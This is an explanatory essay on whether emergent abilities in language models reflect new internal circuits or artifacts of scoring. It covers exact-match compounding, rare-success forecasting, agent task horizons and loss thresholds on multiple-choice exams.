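# Emergent abilities in language models: new circuits or artifacts of measurement

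## What an emergent ability is, and the two readings of it

An emergent ability is one that larger language models have and small ones lack, and that cannot be predicted from the small models' scores. Researchers adopted the term in 2022 to describe test scores that stay at the level of guessing as models grow, then rise steeply past some size. This pattern has two competing explanations. On the metric reading, the rise comes from how people score or sample the answers, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. On the circuit reading, the rise occurs when a new mechanism forms inside the network. The dispute bears on whether networks that grow or train longer only accumulate narrow rules or replace them with general procedures.

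### Loss, scale and scores

A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that does come next, and nudges the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights, so that this token would have had a somewhat higher probability. The measure of error is the per-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

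$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct token})$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The loss also reflects changes that no user would notice. If the correct token's probability goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, but the model still almost never produces the right answer.

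Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the amount of training computation, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). Average loss falls with scale along a very regular curve. A common idealization is the power law $L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$ are constants, so each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor below one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites predictable loss curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers can therefore fit the curve on small models and forecast the loss of a large one.

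A model's score on a particular task comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions plus a rule for marking the answers. Exact-match marking gives credit only when the output is identical to the target. Multiple-choice marking gives credit when the right option has the highest probability. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes such a score as an average, $A_s = \mathbb{E}[m(M_s, x, y)]$, where $M_s$ is the model at scale $s$, $x$ a question, $y$ its answer and $m$ the marking rule. Zhao treats the sequence of models, the pool of questions and the marking rule as parts of the definition. Changing the questions or the marking rule can change the shape of the curve of score against scale, even if the models stay the same.

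### The 2022 definition and its arithmetic example

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They adapted the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", in which a system behaves in qualitatively new ways as it grows. In practice, they identify an emergent ability from a graph of performance against scale, where performance stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above it.

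"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes its arithmetic example from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The task combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and the model sees two worked examples before each question. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then start to improve at about $2 \cdot 10^{22}$ FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models start to improve at about $10^{23}$ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). GPT-3 dates from 2020 and LaMDA from 2022. Current models do such arithmetic routinely, but the older results matter because the debate about emergence developed around them.

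The two model families cross the threshold at sizes that differ by a factor of five, so the threshold doesn't depend on arithmetic alone. Wei and colleagues make the same point with PaLM, a later Google model. At 62 billion parameters, PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data or because it splits numbers into single digits. Accuracy also keeps rising after the threshold. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites GPT-3 scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Most of the rise happens between the last two sizes, and there is no GPT-3 model between them to show whether it is gradual or sudden.

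Emergent abilities impressed people because researchers had failed to predict them. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the problem and proposed a different design. Google then scaled up GPT-3's general design, and its PaLM model beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

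Wei and colleagues also found some support for both readings when they compared scores with loss. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped, they plotted the loss on the correct answer next to the score. In all six, the loss improved while the score stayed near random, so the small models were making progress that the score didn't show. For three tasks in which the model writes out its answer, the error rate was nearly 100% up to about $10^{22}$ FLOPs (27 billion parameters), yet the loss was already falling. But the loss curve also bent at the scale where the score began to rise sharply, which the paper calls an "elbow".

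The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and on these the falling loss is weaker evidence of hidden progress than it looks. Among small models, the probabilities of both right and wrong answers rose with model size, because larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. The two probabilities diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. Loss on the correct answer can therefore fall for a while without models getting any better at telling that answer from the alternatives.

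### The metric reading

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the clearest statement of the metric reading. For the same task, model family and outputs, whether a jump appears depends on the score the researcher chooses. If the probability of each correct token rises smoothly with scale, a score that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer will stay near zero across many model sizes and then rise sharply. Two sampling problems exaggerate the jump. A test of a hundred questions is too small to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero, so weak models look entirely incapable. And with only a handful of large models on the graph, a steep but continuous rise looks like a sudden one.

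Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) offers a good analogy, an athlete in training who jumps a little higher each week. The height of the jumps rises smoothly, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for weeks and then rises fast, even though nothing special happened to the athlete in the week of the first clear jump.

In support of the measurement reading, Schaeffer and colleagues report that more than 92% of the hand-annotated emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appear under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those rules anyway. But BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps mostly do not appear under the other scores.

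Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They rescored three tasks with partial-credit metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap between the output and the target, and the jumps remained. This defence is weaker than it first appears, because partial-credit scores can also change steeply. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one version of ROUGE drops steeply when the error rate per token goes from 5% to 10%. Zhao points out that the mix of questions can also create an apparent jump. If easy questions get worse or level off with scale while hard ones improve, the average can look stagnant and then rise suddenly, although neither group jumps.

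Even on the metric reading, the largest GPT-3 model could add three-digit numbers and the small ones could not. That reading concerns whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They argue that earlier claims of such abilities may well be products of the analysis.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, answered that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. Wei granted that a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if it could forecast the sharp one, but knew of no substantial evidence that it could. Windows on Theory makes a similar argument about tasks with many steps. A long piece of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, so the sharpness of its success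 rate doesn't come from an arbitrary choice of metric, and people may not know how to break a task into predictable steps until they have solved it. Both replies defend the practical importance of jumps, but they don't show that anything new formed inside the network.

### The circuit reading

On the circuit reading, an emergent ability appears because a new circuit forms in the model. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a part of the network's computation graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) and MLP layers (which transform the information at each position), or the features these components represent. Its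 edges are the flow of information between nodes.

The strongest form of the circuit reading holds that, up to some point, the network has no circuit for the task or uses a cruder one. Past that point a new circuit exists, the ability depends on it, and the change shows up in measurements that don't depend on a pass mark. This reading makes predictions that don't depend on how answers are marked. Disabling the circuit (ablation) should remove the ability, and copying the circuit's internal values into a run or checkpoint that lacks the ability (activation patching) should produce it. Zhao asks for both kinds of evidence before accepting what he calls mechanistic emergence, as well as a feature or circuit that predicts the ability and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

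*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind. Researchers patched a handful of attention heads in pretrained language models and elicited an ability before it would have arisen naturally. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because other researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations. Barez and colleagues leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. A smooth overall loss is compatible with the circuit reading, since many sudden gains at different moments can average out to a smooth curve.

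Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that interpretability research has begun to identify mechanisms behind a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been studied this way. They also consider the debate over the shape of performance curves somewhat beside the point, because an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. Krakauer and colleagues agree. They would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system reorganizes internally so that a new and simpler description predicts its behaviour, whether or not the change is sudden.

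The two readings are also more compatible than the debate suggests. A circuit could form gradually while exact-match marking makes the last part of its improvement appear as a sudden jump in the score. Zhao describes another possibility that doesn't fit neatly into either reading. In physics, a small sample changes state over a broad range of temperatures, and the range narrows as the sample grows. Similarly, a score might vary smoothly with the task's conditions in every finite model, but the transition would narrow as models grow and become a true jump only in the limit of infinite scale.

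### Heuristics, general algorithms and consolidation

Finding a circuit does not settle whether it uses many heuristics or a general algorithm. A heuristic is a narrow rule that applies to some inputs and favours certain answers without solving the task in general. In the three-digit addition example, one heuristic could favour answers ending in 0 when both numbers end in 5, and another could favour answers between 600 and 800 when the numbers are near 300 and 400. A network could hold hundreds of these rules, and if enough of them overlap, together they may single out the right sum. A general algorithm, such as adding the digits column by column and carrying, is one procedure that gives correct answers across the task's whole range, including inputs unlike those in training. Consolidation happens when a general algorithm replaces or absorbs many heuristics, through more training or greater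 scale.

Krakauer and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of capability. A pocket calculator contains many efficient routines, but it can't draw analogies between them or modify one into another. A gifted mathematician, who is often rather poor at calculation, explains more and more with a modest set of ideas, such as the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. The researchers think language models have at best shown the calculator's kind of capability, and that the mathematician's kind remains unproven.

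The difference matters for anyone who wants to reason about advanced AI with theories of idealized agents. Decision theory, for instance, describes an agent that brings one set of beliefs and one set of preferences to every choice. That description fits poorly if a network runs on many context-dependent rules, because different rules may apply in different settings. Its behaviour in one setting is then weak evidence about its behaviour in another, and it may have no consistent overall preferences. The description fits better if the network runs a few general procedures, and observations in familiar settings are then a better guide to new ones. The connection is loose, since an addition routine is not a preference, and a network could consolidate its arithmetic while the rest of its behaviour still depended on many separate rules. Still, if training regularly turns heuristics into general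 algorithms, that is some reason to expect the idealized theories to fit better as models grow.

### Two kinds of jump, and three questions

Jumps appear along two axes, and writers on emergence often switch between them without saying so. A jump along the scale axis is a difference between separately trained networks. The points on such a graph are far apart. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei concedes that the rise would probably look continuous with enough sizes in between, but argues that it still counts as emergent because no one could extrapolate it from the flat stretch before it.

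A jump during training happens within a single network, so researchers can save checkpoints (copies of the weights at successive moments) and examine the network before, during and after the change. Rapid improvement after a long plateau is usually called abrupt learning. The best-known case in language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns.

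Most evidence about mechanisms comes from studying networks during training, whereas the original claims were about scale. The two could be linked if larger networks reach a given transition after less data. Many model families use the same amount of training data for every size, as Wei and colleagues mention, so the large models would make the transition before training ends and the small ones would not. This hypothesis needs checking in each case. Small experimental networks also differ from language models in data, in regularization and in how often they see each example. Barez and colleagues caution that current studies have not shown that quantitative results about delayed generalization on small closed tasks carry over directly to large-scale pretraining.

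Three questions help separate the evidence: whether the behaviour curve is sharp, whether a mechanism formed at that point, and whether that mechanism is general. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The hurdle-jumper has a sharp curve but no new mechanism. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the general mechanism develops gradually before the test score jumps, so the jump does not show when the mechanism formed. A circuit can also form abruptly but implement only a heuristic.

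Each question also needs a different test. To find out whether a curve is sharp, researchers need continuous scores, more test questions and more closely spaced models or checkpoints. To find out whether a mechanism formed at the jump, they need to measure the network's internals before and after it, and to intervene by ablation or patching. Generality is the hardest to establish. Researchers commonly judge a proposed circuit by whether it reproduces the model's performance on a chosen set of questions, but a large enough set of heuristics could pass that test as well as an algorithm could. Their performance would differ only on inputs unlike those in training, such as longer numbers or unfamiliar combinations.

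## How exact-match scoring produced a jump in GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues used a short mathematical model of exact-match scoring, which gives credit for a sum only if every digit is right, to argue that the jump was an artifact of measurement. GPT-3's arithmetic scores fit their model fairly well. But their model assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they knew to be false, so a smooth curve is limited evidence about what happened inside the network.

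### From loss to accuracy

The derivation starts from the power law for per-token loss, $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ negative. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, that probability is

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and that the researcher gives credit only if all of them are correct. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

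$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L = \exp\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Token edit distance is a more lenient score that counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the right answer. If the only errors are wrong tokens, the expected distance is $L(1-p)$. For a five-token answer, the two scores compare as follows:

| Probability per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected edit distance |
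|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token from the average answer, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, so edit distance improves equally in both cases. Exact-match accuracy rises by 14 percentage points in the first case and by 42, three times as much, in the second.

On a graph with a logarithmic axis for model size, multiplying the loss by the answer length $L$ shifts the accuracy curve to the right without changing its shape. A model must be $5^{1/|\alpha|}$ times as large to match, on a five-token answer, a smaller model's accuracy on a single token. If $\alpha$ is −0.5, that is 25 times as large. Longer answers therefore push the flat early part of the curve into the range of sizes that researchers have trained, where the ability looks absent.

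GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition (1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion) allow a rough check. The two smaller models' scores are enough to fix the curve, because $L$ and $c$ act together as one constant. At 175 billion parameters, that curve predicts about 72%, not far from the actual 80%. The check is imprecise, since rounding in the two small scores could move the prediction anywhere between about 60% and 83%, but a single power law would produce roughly the observed rise from 8% to 80%.

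### Three predictions about GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from the model and tested them on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's programming interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers.

Schaeffer et al. first predicted that the jump would disappear under a different score. With exact match, accuracy jumped on both tasks when the answer had four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. Since the outputs stayed fixed, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two graphs. But four models are too few to establish that the improvement is smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and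 a sudden change anywhere in that gap would not show on either graph.

Schaeffer and colleagues next predicted that a larger test would reveal rare successes even under exact match. When they generated more problems, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks. This result weakens the original claims more than the rescoring does, because it doesn't depend on a substitute metric. The small models could already do this arithmetic, though very rarely, and the earlier tests had too few problems to show it.

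Finally, accuracy should fall by roughly the same factor with each extra digit in the answer, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Both predictions held approximately. This is the most direct support for $p^L$, since the formula describes how accuracy depends on length.

### BIG-Bench, LaMDA and vision models

Researchers could not query most other model families at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they divided the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. A high value means most of the improvement came in a few steps. By this measure, possible emergent abilities appeared under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. The hand-annotated list of emergent abilities involved only four metrics, and most of the abilities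 on it were scored by exact match or multiple choice.

Some of those jumps may also be luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, so a few curves will jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, although the product of their figures is about 90,000. Either number is large enough to make chance a reasonable concern.

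Compounding errors can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tasks, because the model makes only one choice per question. A threshold would explain them instead. If the probability of the right answer to a two-option question goes from 0.45 to 0.55, the mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, only moves from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better). Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice marking, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared.

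But a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task. On two-option questions, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence averages 0.5, while one that gives both options a probability of 0.5 averages 0.25 even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Small models that merely become less overconfident would therefore show a smooth early improvement. On some multiple-choice exams, the jump may also remain under a continuous score.

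In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff jumped. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, they got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters and digits.

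A scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but the vision experiments can't establish that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues' preprint attributes emergent abilities to the researcher's choice of metric, "not fundamental changes in model family behavior". The evidence supports the weaker claim in their later conference version, that the choice of metric can explain the observations without requiring such changes.

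### When errors come together

According to a footnote in the preprint, the independence assumption is untrue but serves as an approximation that reproduces the published curves. The assumption matters because exact-match accuracy depends on how errors are spread across answers, as well as on how many there are. If answers are five tokens long and the average probability of getting a token right is 0.8, the average edit distance is 1. A model that got exactly one token wrong in every answer would have an exact-match accuracy of zero, while one that got four answers in five entirely right and missed every token in the fifth would score 80%. Independent errors would give 33%. Exact-match accuracy could therefore rise from zero to 80% while the average edit distance stayed at 1.

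Errors in arithmetic plausibly cluster. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the inputs, and the rough size of the inputs is often enough to determine the first digit. A model with heuristics for both would earn steady partial credit but still fail most sums, because the middle digits need carrying. Studies of Llama and Pythia models suggest that these models do build sums from many narrow rules. If a model with such heuristics then acquired a procedure for carrying, many of its remaining errors would vanish together. A smooth edit-distance curve doesn't rule out a new mechanism, because edit distance averages over all the digits. A smooth average over many tasks doesn't rule one out either, because sudden gains at different model sizes can add up to a smooth curve.

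In the length test, GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. If its errors always occurred together, accuracy would barely have depended on length, so treating the errors as independent seems to be a tolerable approximation. It describes only the model's outputs, and the experiments did not measure the network's internals.

### Wei's replies

Wei's reply that exact match is often the score people care about has little bearing on what causes the jumps. Wei's other replies address the cause more directly, but they vary in strength.

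Wei's best example is a BIG-Bench task in which models convert English text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. On this task, the loss itself has a large kink at the model size where the score rises. The derivation of $p^L$ assumes that loss falls along a smooth power law, so the formula can't explain that kink. Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. $p^L$ falls only if the probability of correct tokens falls, so on those tasks the probabilities must have fallen for a while, even though average loss over all text kept improving.

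Some critics had attributed the jump to the logarithmic axis on which researchers usually plot model size. Wei redrew one graph with a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. I think this settles little, because exact-match scoring would produce a rise on either axis.

Wei's example of a qualitative change is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It makes small models worse and large models much better, but compounding errors explain this fairly well. Raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 99% raises the success rate of a ten-step chain from 11% to 90%. A small model may do better by guessing the answer directly than by attempting ten steps.

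That leaves the practical test that Wei had set, which is to forecast a large model's exact-match score from measurements of small ones.

### Counting very rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures small success rates with a method called PassUntil. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, until it has produced a set number of correct answers, usually one or two. If it needs $K$ attempts to produce $r$ correct answers, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. With a limit of 100,000 attempts on most tasks, the method can detect success rates near one in 100,000. It also measures the score people care about, so researchers don't need a smooth substitute.

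Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula for $p^L$ into a straight line:

$$\log(-\log \text{accuracy}) = \alpha \log N + \text{constant}$$

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they fitted this line to each problem separately, also using the loss on the hardest ones. They predicted that the largest model in the first series would score 5.987%, and it scored 5.990%. For the second series, they predicted 4.40% and measured 4.28%. They were less accurate on Emoji Movie, a task where the model names a film from a row of emojis and a standard example of an emergent ability. They predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%.

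These forecasts meet part of Wei's challenge by showing that scores conventional tests would record as zero improve along a regular curve. But the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and every score that Hu and colleagues predicted was below 7%. They did not forecast a jump to high accuracy across a gap like the one between GPT-3's 13 and 175 billion parameters. PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide the very low success rates it is meant to measure. More recently, Berti and colleagues describe a predictor trained on the results of many past language-model experiments. It predicted ordinary held-out results very well, but emergent abilities were still harder to predict than others.

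Compounding did not explain all the curves. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015! after four examples. On five, the line bent downwards, meaning accuracy improved at an accelerating rate that no single power law can match. On the other three, the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts, so the curves were incomplete.

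The number of steps alone doesn't explain the bend in these tasks, because Hu and colleagues proved that extra steps bend the line the other way. Suppose that step $i$ has loss $c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$, with $\alpha_i$ now positive. The losses add up, and $\log \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$ is a convex function of $\log N$. The total loss falls quickly at first as the easy steps improve, then more slowly as the slowest-improving step comes to account for most of it. The line is straight only if all the steps improve at the same rate.

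They propose instead that the model contains two circuits for the task. The first gives better answers in small models, but the second improves faster with size and eventually overtakes it. If each circuit follows its own straight line and the model always uses the better one, the combined line bends in the observed direction. A blend of two circuits fit the data more closely than a single power law.

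This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence for the circuit reading. The two-circuit formula has twice as many adjustable numbers, and there were at most seven model sizes to fit. Hu and colleagues call their validation superficial and say that the underlying mechanism remains unknown. A mixture of easy and hard questions could also bend the line this way. Once a model has nearly solved the easy questions, progress on the hard ones can make the average error fall faster than before, even if each question follows its own power law. Hu and colleagues fitted each of these eight tasks only as a whole set, assuming that the questions in it were about equally difficult. The five curves do show that the compounding of smoothly improving steps can't be the full explanation.

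### The same arithmetic over long tasks

The formula $p^L$ applies to any job that a single mistake would ruin, with steps in place of tokens. One can also turn it around, choose a success rate $s$, and ask how long a task the model can complete at that rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which a test of single steps might not detect, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds. On a 300-step task, the first model would succeed 5% of the time and the second 74%, and someone comparing those scores might well conclude that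 the second had a new ability.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well this holds with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share of runs without a mistake would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

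The models became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. They attribute this drop to the length of the text, and it was smaller in larger models. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, and larger models were no less vulnerable to this effect. A model that has made mistakes becomes more likely to make others, so its errors are not independent. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer.

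Reasoning models could also handle far more additions in one turn. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, those figures would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would be enough for GPT-5 to do eighteen times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

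Real tasks don't divide so neatly into steps, so METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR reported in 2025 that the horizons of leading agents were doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

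Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because the risk of failure compounds. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should then be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents fail on short tasks more often than Ord's rule implies.

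In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had found that every model succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

That conclusion may also be a product of averaging. Suppose agents fail at 10% of steps in hard tasks and 1% in easy ones. After 20 steps, 12% of the hard runs and 82% of the easy runs are still going. The average failure rate among the remaining runs has dropped sharply, although the rate within each task hasn't changed. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that such mixtures can produce the same curves that seemed to show a declining failure rate. Success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish the two explanations.

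Ruiqi Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, giving them a short and a long version of the same problem. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A step's chance of success therefore depends on the rest of the task, and there may be no single $p$ to raise to a power.

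Compounding can also predict too low a success rate. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models carry out chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated online services. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicts that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would pass, but 74.4% did. These figures exclude two of the eleven services, in which no model passed the full chain. Part of the gap probably comes from the marking, because the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated success, since a model that passes the early subtasks in a service tends to pass the later ones too.

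## Multiple-choice exams, where a continuous score may leave the jump in place

Jumps on multiple-choice exams are harder to explain as artifacts of the metric than jumps in arithmetic, because errors can't compound within a one-letter answer. On several of these exams, the jump also remains when researchers replace accuracy with a continuous score. But the remaining jump is a bend in the curve, which a smooth relation could produce, and part of it may come from models learning how to answer with a letter.

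The best-studied case is MMLU, a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Leading models now score highly on it, but it was one of the standard examples of emergence. Wei and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter versions of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The largest versions, with 70 and 280 billion parameters respectively, scored well above that.

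### Three ways to mark one question

The model reads a question, four options labelled A to D, and a line such as "The correct answer is:". It then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the four letters. In a sample item from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the question is what colour corn is and option A is "yellow", so the model is correct if it gives A a higher probability than B, C or D.

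Accuracy depends only on which letter has the highest probability. A second score is the probability of the right letter itself, often rescaled so that the four options add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_j (y_j - p_j)^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0. Suppose that A is correct, B is a tempting mistake, and five models of increasing size answer the question:

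| Model | A (correct) | B | C and D, each | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.48 |

The probability of A rises by the same amount at every step, and the Brier score improves almost as evenly, but accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 between the third and fourth models.

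A long plateau followed by a steep rise in exam accuracy requires many questions to flip from wrong to right within a narrow range of model sizes. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, and if they flipped at different sizes, average accuracy would rise gradually. The marking rule doesn't explain why so many would flip at similar sizes.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted exam scores against pretraining loss (the average per-token loss on the training text) instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, roughly 200 in all, and evaluated the models on 12 tests.

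On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K math word problems in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 11%. A small model did as well as a large one with the same loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

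A threshold in loss can account for a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same amount of data, loss depends on the number of parameters roughly as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is positive here and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no model size can get below. A model then passes the loss threshold $\eta$ when

$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Training on more data lowers a model's loss, so a smaller model can pass the exam. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better-filtered data.

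Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the loss fell to the same threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached that threshold. A model scores 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of 25% whatever the question. A drop towards 0.75 can come from reduced overconfidence alone, so Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

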